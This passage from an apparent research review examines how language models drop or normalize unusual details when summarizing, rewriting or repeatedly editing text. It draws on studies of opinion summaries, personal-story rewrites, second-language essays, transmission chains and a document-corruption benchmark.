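The two methods mostly picked out different people. Of the people in either minority, only 9% were in both for tariffs and about 10% for AI, though small groups seldom overlap much. For tariffs, the researchers also report an "intersection rate" of 0.018. If this is the share of all 1,000 opinions, 18 people were in both groups and about 110 said that their view differed from most. Chance alone would put about 12 people in both, so the two kinds of minority are weakly related.

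The examples suggest why. One person who claimed to hold a minority view wrote that they were unsure whether tariffs would help or harm and wanted more data, but many others wrote the same. The person who brews kombucha did not claim to hold a minority view.

### How large is a gap of 0.04?

The scoring model learned from human ratings. Each rater wrote an opinion, rated on a five-point scale how well a summary captured it, and then compared that summary with another. To combine the two tasks, the researchers put all the ratings on a scale from −1 to 7 and then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the final scale, so a gap of 0.04 is about a third of a rating point and 0.08 is about two-thirds.

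These gaps are fairly large compared with the differences between models. The best of the 18 models scored 0.622 overall and the worst scored 0.550, a difference of 0.072. The gap for the self-declared minority on tariffs was, at its largest, similar to that difference. The comparison is only approximate because the overall scores also cover informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policy.

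An average gap could come from omission, where a few opinions vanish, or from normalization, where many become slightly vaguer, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an opinion scores 0.8 if the summary mentions it and 0.2 if it doesn't. A gap of 0.04 would then mean that the summary leaves out about 7 more opinions per 100 outliers than per 100 other opinions. But the same gap could appear if the summary mentioned every outlier a little less exactly.

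Another concern is the scoring model's accuracy, since its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with those of human raters. That is much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model in the test, but it leaves plenty of room for error. Errors related to how unusual an opinion is would not cancel out over hundreds of opinions, while random errors mostly would.

Like the judges in the previous section, the scoring model might make more mistakes on unusual content than on ordinary content, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. The random groups don't rule this out, because most of the opinions in them are ordinary.

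The researchers could partly check this with their existing data. They collected 4,500 ratings from people who had also written their own opinion. Applying the local outlier factor to those opinions would show, without the scoring model, whether people with unusual views gave lower ratings. But these people rated summaries of other people's opinions, so this would test how well summaries represent unusual views in general, not whether a model drops an unusual opinion from its source.

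### Position, clarity and fair shares

Unusual content may go missing for reasons other than its unusualness. One is its position. Zhou and colleagues calculated the average position of the words that models kept,

$$\text{average position} = \frac{\sum_t I(t)\, p(t)}{\sum_t I(t)},$$

where $I(t)$ is a word's importance score and $p(t)$ is its place in the document, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The models leaned moderately towards the beginning, most strongly in news articles, where journalists usually put the main points first. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) likewise reports that 10% of models' summaries focused disproportionately on the beginning of the source. In long documents, the middle may be at most risk. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Wan and colleagues, who found that models pay too little attention to it.

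A preference for the beginning could look like selective loss. Suppose a model keeps 60% of the details in the first half of a letter and 40% of those in the second half. Ordinary details are spread evenly, but 70% of unusual ones come in the second half, because patients tend to leave their odd worries until last. The model will then keep 50% of the ordinary details and 46% of the unusual ones. Its selective loss will be 4 percentage points, even though unusualness has no effect on what it keeps. Researchers can avoid this by testing the same detail in different places in the letter.

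A comment's position in the list probably doesn't explain the gaps in DeliberationBank. Two models' scores showed no consistent rise or fall from the start to the end of lists of 500 and 1,000 comments.

They suggest that lack of clarity explains the gap for the self-declared minority, since these people often sounded unsure of their views. This is plausible, but they give examples and don't test it. A simple test would be to rewrite the hesitant opinions in confident language, without changing their content, and see whether the summaries represent them better. If so, the models are losing these opinions because of how people express them, which would still be unfair to hesitant people but would not be a bias against unusual views.

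Another possible explanation for the outliers' gap, as the first section noted, is that the summary gives each opinion a fair share of its space. A 300-word summary of 1,000 opinions has less than a third of a word for each, so a gap of 0.04 could be appropriate, or even too small. This explanation is weaker for the self-declared minority, because many of those people seem to hold common views.

Researchers could separate the two explanations for the outliers by changing how many people give an unusual opinion. They could add 30 differently worded opinions from people who use AI to brew kombucha, and 30 from people who use it for something more predictable, such as planning meals. Both uses should then get equal space in the summary. If the summaries mentioned kombucha as often as meal planning, the original gap probably arose because so few people mentioned each unusual use. If they still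 mentioned kombucha less often, or turned it into "hobbies", the models would be representing an improbable opinion less faithfully than a probable one with equal support.

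## What changes when a model rewrites a person's text

Unlike a summary, a rewrite doesn't have to leave anything out. When a patient asks a model to tidy her letter, the model has room to keep every fact and most of her wording, so lack of space can't explain why an unusual detail disappears. However, most studies of rewriting measure style, and they provide much weaker evidence about whether models keep the facts.

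### How personal stories change

*Voice Under Revision* used 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from a collection that includes transcribed oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another asked it only to rewrite the story, and the third asked it to improve the story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

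The study measures 13 features of style and reports each change as an effect size called Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average in the rewrites} - \text{average in the originals}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation describes how much texts normally differ from one another. Suppose the original stories average 8 commas, with a standard deviation of 4, and the rewrites average 12. Then $d$ is 1, and if the numbers follow a bell curve, the average rewrite has more commas than about 84% of the originals. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

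When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction as one another. On average, words became 8.5% longer ($d$ = 1.50), commas became 67% more frequent (1.40) and a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53% (1.59). The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. First-person pronouns became 9% less frequent (−0.57) and contractions 31% less frequent (−0.48). For example, one person wrote "I can't stop crying" after a break-up, and GPT-5.4 changed it to "I cannot stop crying".

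The effect sizes for contractions and pronouns aren't directly comparable with the others, because the researcher divided the change in those features by how much it varied from story to story. A large but uneven change can therefore have a modest $d$.

The changes were about as large when the prompt didn't include the word "improve", so that word doesn't explain them. The average effect size, ignoring signs, was 1.11 with "improve" and 1.16 when the prompt asked only for a rewrite. The models differed much more, from 0.60 for GPT-5.4 to 1.45 for Gemini, and the pattern held when the researcher varied the randomness of decoding.

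Contractions fell most in the oral histories ($d$ = −1.15), less in the Reddit posts (−0.53) and least in the recollections (−0.11), which were already fairly formal.

These figures only partly fit the idea, mentioned in the first section, that rewriting moves texts towards a common register. The Reddit posts started with more contractions than the oral histories, so a simple pull towards formality should have affected them most. The paper also describes a slight increase in contractions in the recollections, which conflicts with the negative effect size. The safest reading is that contractions there hardly changed.

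### More predictable text

The researcher also measured the *perplexity* of the stories, which is calculated from the average surprisal of their $N$ pieces:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely pieces of text. GPT-2, which did none of the rewriting, had a perplexity of 22.8 on the originals, 17.7 on GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 on Claude's and 21.8 on Gemini's.

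The rewrites were therefore more predictable to GPT-2, even though their vocabulary was more varied. But lower perplexity doesn't show that they lost unusual details, because correcting a misspelling also lowers it, as does adding predictable phrases around an unusual detail that the model kept. GPT-5.4 changed the 13 features least and lowered perplexity most, so the amount of stylistic change is a poor guide to how much more predictable the text becomes.

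Researchers could calculate the surprisal of each detail in the original and check whether the rewrite keeps it.

### Asking the model to keep the author's voice

Asking a model to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average effect size by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. Vocabulary variety, for example, rose by 35% instead of 53%. The average effect was still close to the threshold for a large one.

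The researcher suggests that such a request limits what models add better than it protects what they remove. Some of the 13 features support this. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, while the decreases in first-person pronouns and in function words, such as "the" and "of", shrank by only 10% to 15%. But the fall in contractions almost disappeared, even though that is a removal. Five further measures of how narrators describe events also give a mixed picture:

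| Feature | $d$ when asked to improve | $d$ when asked to keep the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person actions, such as "I walked" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Causal words, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |

The request best protected clauses about actions and perceptions, which the models otherwise tended to remove. Many of the measures are shares of the text, so an apparent removal may be an addition. For example, if a model adds ten nouns and deletes nothing, the share of function words falls. The suggested difference may hold for some features, but it isn't well established as a general rule.

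Asking Claude to preserve the writer's voice brought its rewrites closer to the originals on average, but also made them more like one another. Variation between stories shrank on 95% of 58 measures, compared with 78% when Claude was simply asked to improve the text. For example, one person described "the purest form of happiness" after cheering up a stranger, and Claude's voice-preserving rewrite described happiness "that settles over you softly".

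One general sentence is a fairly weak instruction. A user who listed the features to keep, such as contractions and dialect words, might get better results. But the model might then correct fewer errors, as Karpo and Chernodub found with models told not to paraphrase.

### Comparing models with human writers

The study of personal stories doesn't include human revisions, so it can't show how much of the change is normal for editing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and each student had revised a first draft after expert feedback.

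The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The five instructions were to make a general revision, make minimal edits, correct only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand its ideas.

The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

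Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the passage contradicted itself. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about introducing the cars efficiently.

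In the grammar test, models told to correct only grammar also received expert feedback on claims and evidence, which may have prompted them to change the argument. But the researchers also ran the models without feedback, and the shifts in emotional language were even larger, so the feedback probably doesn't explain most of the changes. A few chosen examples can't show how often models reverse a writer's point.

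In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among the 45 people without access. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the group without access did, but were about as satisfied with them. People who used the model lightly gave ratings similar to those of the group without access.

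This is weak evidence that the model made people neutral, because participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Participants also wrote new essays, so there was no original text whose details the model could lose.

### Does the content survive?

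The two studies disagree about meaning. *Voice Under Revision* concludes that rewriting mainly changes form, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it changes meaning as well. Both rely partly on the same small embedding model, MiniLM, which represents a text as a list of numbers. The usual way to compare two such lists, $u$ and $v$, is their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

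The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The personal stories and their rewrites averaged 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. The researcher took the high scores to confirm that the rewrites had kept the content.

A simplified calculation shows why such a score can miss a changed fact. Suppose a letter has 20 sentences, each with its own list of numbers, and the letter's list is their average. Suppose also that the sentences' lists are equally long and unrelated to one another. Replacing one sentence with an unrelated one lowers the letter's similarity to 0.95. If the new sentence differs only in one word and has a similarity of 0.9 to the old one, the letter's similarity is

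$$\frac{19 + 0.9}{20} = 0.995.$$

Changing "on Mondays" to "daily" in a long letter could easily have an effect this small. Rewording all 20 sentences without changing any facts would lower the score much more. Real embedding models behave in a similar way, though they don't simply average sentences.

*Focus On Facts* tests whether embedding similarity can distinguish a faithful rewrite from one that changes a fact. For each of 8,327 short texts, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite in another style and a near copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". An ordinary embedding model gave the faithful rewrites an average similarity of 0.827 to the originals, and the false copies 0.992. It scored the false copy higher in 99.6% of cases. The faithful rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, which lowered their scores. But even among the quarter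 that had grown least, the false copies scored 0.12 higher on average.

A rewrite can even reverse the meaning of a text, and a similarity score can fail to show it. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "not" to a long sentence about grants leaves the similarity between the two versions at 0.98. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined an automatic check that approves a rewritten instruction if it is similar enough to the original. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96.

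Embeddings do contain some information about such reversals. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets were small, but the result suggests that differences in wording usually hide differences in meaning in these scores.

A similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 therefore shows that a rewrite tells roughly the same story, but not that the dates, doses or odd symptoms are still correct. The opposing evidence has the same weakness, because the large embedding shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues found could come partly from wording. The reversed conclusion they report about self-driving cars is clearer evidence of a change in meaning.

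Another option is to ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one small error in each of 80 passages, such as changing "roughly" to "exactly" or "often" to "always". Four models judged whether the altered passage preserved the original meaning. They then judged a version in which one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had reworded everything except the altered sentence. Finally, they judged the reworded version again with a checklist that told them to look for changes in facts, certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the passage:

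| Judge | Error alone | Error in reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but classed it as minor and approved the passage. The checklist therefore seems to help partly by defining what counts as a change in meaning. It may also make judges too strict. The test included no fully faithful paraphrases, so it can't measure how many good rewrites judges would reject when using the checklist.

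The model that wrote Kaliutau's rewrites had instructions to keep every fact and qualification, but a review of 24 rewrites found a possible shift in meaning, besides the planted error, in 20. The sample is small, and some of the possible shifts may be trivial, but a count like this is more direct evidence of whether content survives than a similarity score is.

### Second-language writers

Writing in a second language is a useful test of normalization, because some of its unusual features are errors and others are just unusual. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, used 450 English essays by learners with nine native languages. They asked GPT-4o to identify each writer's native language from different versions of the essay:

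| Version of the essay | Native language identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal correction by human experts | 85.1% |
| Grammar correction by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% |

Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points when the human experts corrected the errors, and by 24 points when GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar. Most of the larger drop therefore came from changes that the grammar didn't require.

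The prompt for the paraphrase asked the model to preserve meaning and tone. One Hindi speaker's essay repeatedly introduced points with "As we know", and the paraphrase removed some of these phrases. It also changed "learn English" to the vaguer "improve their skills". The paraphrases still averaged 0.85 on a standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

*The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) describes a similar change in a student's essay about smoking. The polished version still argues that smoking is harmful and that governments should ban it, but loses the student's passion and direct appeal to the reader.

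More fluent writers can lose traces of their background too. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to sort academic abstracts into eight groups by the authors' likely language background. Among abstracts published by 2015, one model recognized 56% of those by British authors. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, the same model recognized only 11% of the British ones and labelled about twice as many abstracts American as it had before. The sample had only 50 abstracts per group, and the researchers inferred the authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions.

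### Dialect

Evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests how six open models continue tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the tweets, all six found the standard continuations more predictable than the dialect ones. Results were more mixed when the researchers asked the models to choose the better continuation. Phi-4 chose the standard version 60% of the time, but Gemma-3 chose the dialect version 63% of the time.

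These results fit a prior that favours standard English, but some of the apparent preference could be for text by another model, since Gemini wrote the standard versions and people wrote the dialect ones. Model-written text tends to be more predictable. Dialect is also easier to keep when rewriting a text than when continuing a tweet, because the model can copy the writer's words.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users found writing tools alienating both when the tools didn't recognize their dialect and when they imitated it. A model rewriting a text should probably keep the writer's dialect features and add no others. None of these studies tracks individual regional words such as "nesh", so they can't show how often a rewrite would remove one.

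### The case for editing

Many users want a model to change their style. Someone who asks a model to improve a story is asking for some changes. Nobody asked the writers of the 300 personal stories whether they liked the results. For language learners, sounding more natural may be the whole purpose. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of Japanese school students learning English, describes this as a benefit of language models but warns that they can rewrite more than necessary.

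People who work from a model's draft often like the result too. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to do personal writing tasks, such as wedding vows or an apology. For some tasks they wrote alone, and for others they gave a model details and edited its draft. Editing made the drafts more like their own writing, but the results were still closer to the model's by an automatic measure of style. The participants felt the edited drafts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work from a model's draft in future.

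The automatic measure may detect features that people don't care about, or people may fail to notice how much of the model's style remains. The participants also wrote about different tasks alone and with the model, so the comparison of styles is less exact. They did notice factual problems and reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One edit changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Writers may therefore be better at restoring a specific fact than their own style, at least when they read the draft closely.

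Human editors also normalize text. *Style as a Confound* (2026) describes a professional service whose editors correct grammar and improve word choice and naturalness in academic texts by non-native speakers. The median length of the documents changed by only 6.5 words, but an editor can replace a lot of wording without changing the length.

Some of the loss of variety in academic English came before language models. Utami and Sasano's classifier correctly identified authors' backgrounds for 73% of abstracts published by 2015, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. The researchers suggest that better machine translation contributed to the earlier drop.

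The stronger objection is that models change more than the user's request requires, as the minimal-edit and grammar tests suggest. The students in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues were revising their own essays, so they naturally kept their own voices. A professional editor would be a fairer comparison. Researchers could give a model and an editor the same manuscripts and guidelines, then ask the writers to mark every unwanted change without knowing whether the model or the editor made it.

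## Repeated rewriting and long editing jobs

A single rewrite may lose so few details that researchers can't tell whether unusual ones are lost more often. Having the model rewrite its own output repeatedly can make a small difference easier to detect. Suppose a model keeps 99% of ordinary details and 98% of unusual ones each time it rewrites a letter. By the earlier formula for sample size, detecting that difference after one rewrite would take about 2,300 letters in each group. After 20 rewrites, 82% of the ordinary details and 67% of the unusual ones would remain, and about 130 letters in each group would be enough.

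This assumes that the model loses the same share every time. In the chains that researchers have run, it often doesn't.

### How people retell a strange story

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied chains like this in the early twentieth century. In *Remembering* (1932), he described how English participants retold "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folktale with supernatural elements. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) recount in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* that the tale became shorter and more conventional as it passed from person to person. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts", which removed the supernatural element. Once the story had reached a conventional form, it changed little.

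Bartlett also asked the same people to recall the story several times, but nobody replicated those results for decades, until Bergman and Roediger did in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999). Their participants recalled the story after 15 minutes and again after a week, and some a third time after six months. They forgot more as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they recalled.

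Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, found that recall tends to improve over repeated tests when the gaps between tests are short, even for "The War of the Ghosts", and to decline when they are long. In *Bartlett revisited*, an experiment with word lists, recall held steady when the same person recalled a list repeatedly but fell markedly when the list was passed along a chain of people.

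Many psychologists have concluded from Bartlett's work that memory always distorts. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall (2002) argue that neither his experiments nor his theory supports that conclusion, and that he gave examples of detailed, accurate recall. His theory implies that people should remember some kinds of material fairly well. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* (2022) tests this with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, a familiar story about a ghostly passenger. Over five reproductions, people recalled it better than "The War of the Ghosts". Recall was also better when people were retelling for a strict audience.

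This looks like selective loss of unfamiliar details, but the two stories also differ in many other ways, including how easy they are to follow. Both stories involve ghosts, and a ghost in a car is quite ordinary for an urban myth, so being impossible in the real world can't be enough to make a detail disappear.

### Most of the change comes in the first step

A person in these experiments retells a story from memory, while a model has the text in its input. Breithaupt and colleagues gave ChatGPT the 116 short stories and the instructions that human participants had received, and ran chains of three retellings. ChatGPT shortened the stories sharply in the first retelling and changed them little after that, whereas 55% to 60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new.

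One story is about a lonely man who likes to talk politics with his neighbours. They tell him they have work to do, but he never gets the hint that his views don't interest them. In ChatGPT's first retelling, the neighbours "politely decline due to work", and the next two retellings keep this change. It is a clear case of normalization, because an awkward excuse has become an ordinary reason. ChatGPT couldn't correct the change in later retellings because it was no longer working from the original story. The human participants changed the story much more, and by the end of their chain the man and his wife were fighting about politics.

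Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested which details survive. They used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and material from five earlier studies of people. In four of the five experiments, they asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, fed the result back in twice, and ran five such chains. The experiment on threats had a different setup, with statements about a product instead of a story and five steps instead of three. The table shows how much more of one kind of content ChatGPT kept than of another, averaged over the steps of the chains:

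| Content that ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a gender stereotype, such as a wife cooking for her husband's boss | Contradicts one, such as the wife going out for drinks first | 6 points |
| Negative, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold | Positive, such as a move to business class | 12 points |
| Social, such as a student's affair with a professor | Not social, such as waking up late | 32 points |
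| Threatening, such as a shoe strap that can cause sprained ankles | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 points |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Other content in the same stories | 8 points |

The result for stereotypes fits the idea that models tend to keep predictable details. In the early steps of the original study, people kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotype, but those details lost their advantage later. ChatGPT favoured the stereotypical details from the start. It did so consistently across five chains, but all five began with the same story, so the result may not hold for others. The dinner may also matter more to the plot than the drinks, which could explain part of the result.

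### Why the spiders survived

The last row of the table is evidence against a simple rule that models lose whatever is unusual. It comes from two invented creation myths. In one, the hairs of a character's chin turn into spiders and crawl away. Acerbi and Stubbersfield report that ChatGPT, like people, favoured such biologically counterintuitive content. The 8 points also cover negative and social content, so they don't show how large the advantage was for impossible events alone. But if ChatGPT dropped details because they were improbable in the world, it should have been far more likely to drop the spiders than a wife having drinks with friends.

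Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the preference comes from the training text. People like to remember and repeat certain kinds of content, so they write it often, and a model learns to favour it. On this view, a chin sprouting spiders is fairly typical of a myth, even though it is improbable as an event.

Another possible explanation is that the transformation is important. It is probably the point of its passage, so a summary that omitted it would have little content left. Peyrard's formula also favours details like this one, because readers would not expect them.

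Moving the same event into a different kind of text could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that her chin hairs have turned into spiders. That detail is unusual in a letter to a doctor, but the doctor would want to know it. If models kept the detail in the myth but dropped it from the letter, typicality would be the better explanation.

Under either explanation, a model could still drop the burning hands from the first section's letter. Cold water that burns is strange but not dramatic, and a model that doesn't connect it with fish poisoning may not treat it as important. The dose "on Mondays" is even less dramatic. ChatGPT's strong bias toward threats suggests that the patient could protect such details by stating the danger, for example by writing that a daily dose could poison her.

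As in the retellings, most of the change came in the first step. According to the theory section, a model that corrects likely mistakes should produce this pattern. But the pattern is weak evidence about the cause here, because the prompt asked for a shorter story and most of the shortening happened in the first step.

### Where longer chains end up

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, starting each chain from one of 20 human-written texts. At every step the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked four properties: toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

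They looked for *attractors*, values that texts approach wherever they start. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value at the start:

$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}.$$

If $s$ lies between 0 and 1, further chains would bring every text closer to the attractor, which is at $I/(1-s)$ and has a strength of $1-s$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $I$ is 8 and $s$ is 0.2 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling. The attractor is then at 10 years and has a strength of 0.8. A text that requires 20 years would end at 12, and one that requires 5 years would end at 9, so the collection's range of difficulty would narrow.

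Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Attractors were weakest when models rephrased text and strongest when they continued it, so a precise instruction limits the drift somewhat. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. An angry complaint might therefore become polite after a few passes, even if the writer meant it to sound angry.

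The models differed in the kind of text they converged on. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to strengthen its tendency to make text less toxic but weaken its tendency to change the reading difficulty, so such training may not always make normalization worse.

These measures describe whole texts, so they can't show which details survive. A letter could keep its length, tone and difficulty even if every dose in it changed. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring content. The researchers had small open models translate English passages into another language and back 100 times, then split the results into short claims and checked these against the original.

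Facts disappeared faster when the models translated through Thai than through French. For news articles, the average rate of loss was roughly five times as high through Thai for both main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, although the estimates are imprecise. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from how similar each language is to English and how common it is in the training text. The faster loss through Thai fits the prediction that a model relies more on its prior when the input is hard to process, but the models may simply translate Thai badly.

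One article began with a lorry driver who got a fine after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama changed it as follows:

| Round trips through Thai | What the text describes |
|---|---|
| 2 | A single stone slab damages a car worth "up to" £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a large rock comes off it |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |
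| 100 | A small car gets the compensation |

Some of these changes look like normalization, such as "slabs" becoming a "large rock" and pounds becoming dollars. But a bus that receives compensation is odder than a driver who receives a fine, and the explosion wasn't in the original. One specific detail, the figure of 50,000, survived all 100 rounds. Repeated errors can make a text stranger as well as more ordinary, and a falling score for factual accuracy doesn't show which has happened.

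Mohamed and colleagues also found that they could reduce the distortion by using a more restrictive prompt or by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

### Twenty edits to a working document

Many people ask a model for one edit after another. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on this kind of work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and textile patterns.

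Each edit has an exact inverse, so the original document serves as the answer key:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction, such as to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, it receives the result and the opposite instruction, such as to merge the files back into one in order of date.
3. A program compares the result with the original.
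4. The model continues from its own result with another pair of edits, up to ten pairs in all.

The program breaks each document into its meaningful parts before comparing them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. The score stays the same if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but drops if it becomes 800 g. The program catches changed facts much better than the similarity measures in the previous section. In a harder subset of cases, where the two versions had similar lengths, even GPT-5.4's judgments of similarity correlated at only 0.47 with the program's scores.

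The table gives some of the results. The last column shows what the score would be if every pair of edits lost the same share as the first pair:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 47% |
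| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | Under 1% |

The first three models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 was 50%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and less than 1% for Python code.

The losses slowed as the work went on, perhaps because most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits, so some pairs were used twice. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 ended at 87% when it repeated one pair ten times, but at 67% when the edits varied. Most of the damage from a particular edit seems to happen early on, and a new kind of edit then puts other content at risk.

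The average also doesn't show that a typical document stayed almost intact through several edits and then lost a lot at once. Laban and colleagues call a pair of edits a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini's. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini's had included at least one.

If a model leaves out a whole file when it merges a charity's accounts, ordinary and unusual expenses disappear together. This is very different from the theory of chains, in which repeated rewriting steadily pulls a text towards the expected.

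Weaker models mostly deleted content. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, compared with 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The rest of the loss was content that was present but wrong, which is harder for a user to notice. Some of it could be normalization, but it also includes arithmetic errors, invented content and items in the wrong order.

### Did the errors fall on unusual content?

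Laban and colleagues compare whole documents, using single pairs of edits by GPT-5.2, and don't measure whether unusual details survive. Documents that often repeated the same phrases scored higher ($d$ = 0.26), and those closest to ordinary prose scored lower ($d$ = −0.26). Documents with a more varied vocabulary also tended to score lower, but that result was not statistically significant.

Repetitive documents may score better because they tend to have a clear structure, which could make them easier to split and merge, so their scores don't establish that unpredictable content suffers more. Ordinary prose is also not unusual for a language model. A repetitive table that scores well overall could still lose its one odd row, because the surrounding rows make a different entry seem more likely.

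Researchers could answer the question by running the surprisal test suggested earlier for summaries on the benchmark, because its programs already break many documents into items such as ingredients or payments. Comparing surprising and ordinary items from the same document would also remove the large effect of document length. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 had kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% at 10,000 tokens.

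Even then, the test would leave out much of what makes a personal letter unusual. The benchmark excludes requests like "Improve the style" because they have no exact inverse, and its programs mostly don't count wording changes that don't alter the facts, so a model could replace "nesh" in every document without losing many points.

### What the 25% means in practice

The headline figure comes from a stress test in which nobody checks the work between edits. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a diagnostic tool, not a measure of a model's overall ability, its success at tasks or users' satisfaction. The researchers say they aren't arguing against using AI for professional work, and that commercial systems can reduce the losses with repeated checks and specialized tools.

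In the study, four OpenAI models lost an average of 6 points more when they had basic tools to read and write files and run code, although GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points more. Microsoft cautions that this simple setup doesn't represent systems built for a particular kind of work. A user can avoid part of the problem by keeping the original and comparing each new version with it, which the models in these chains could not do.

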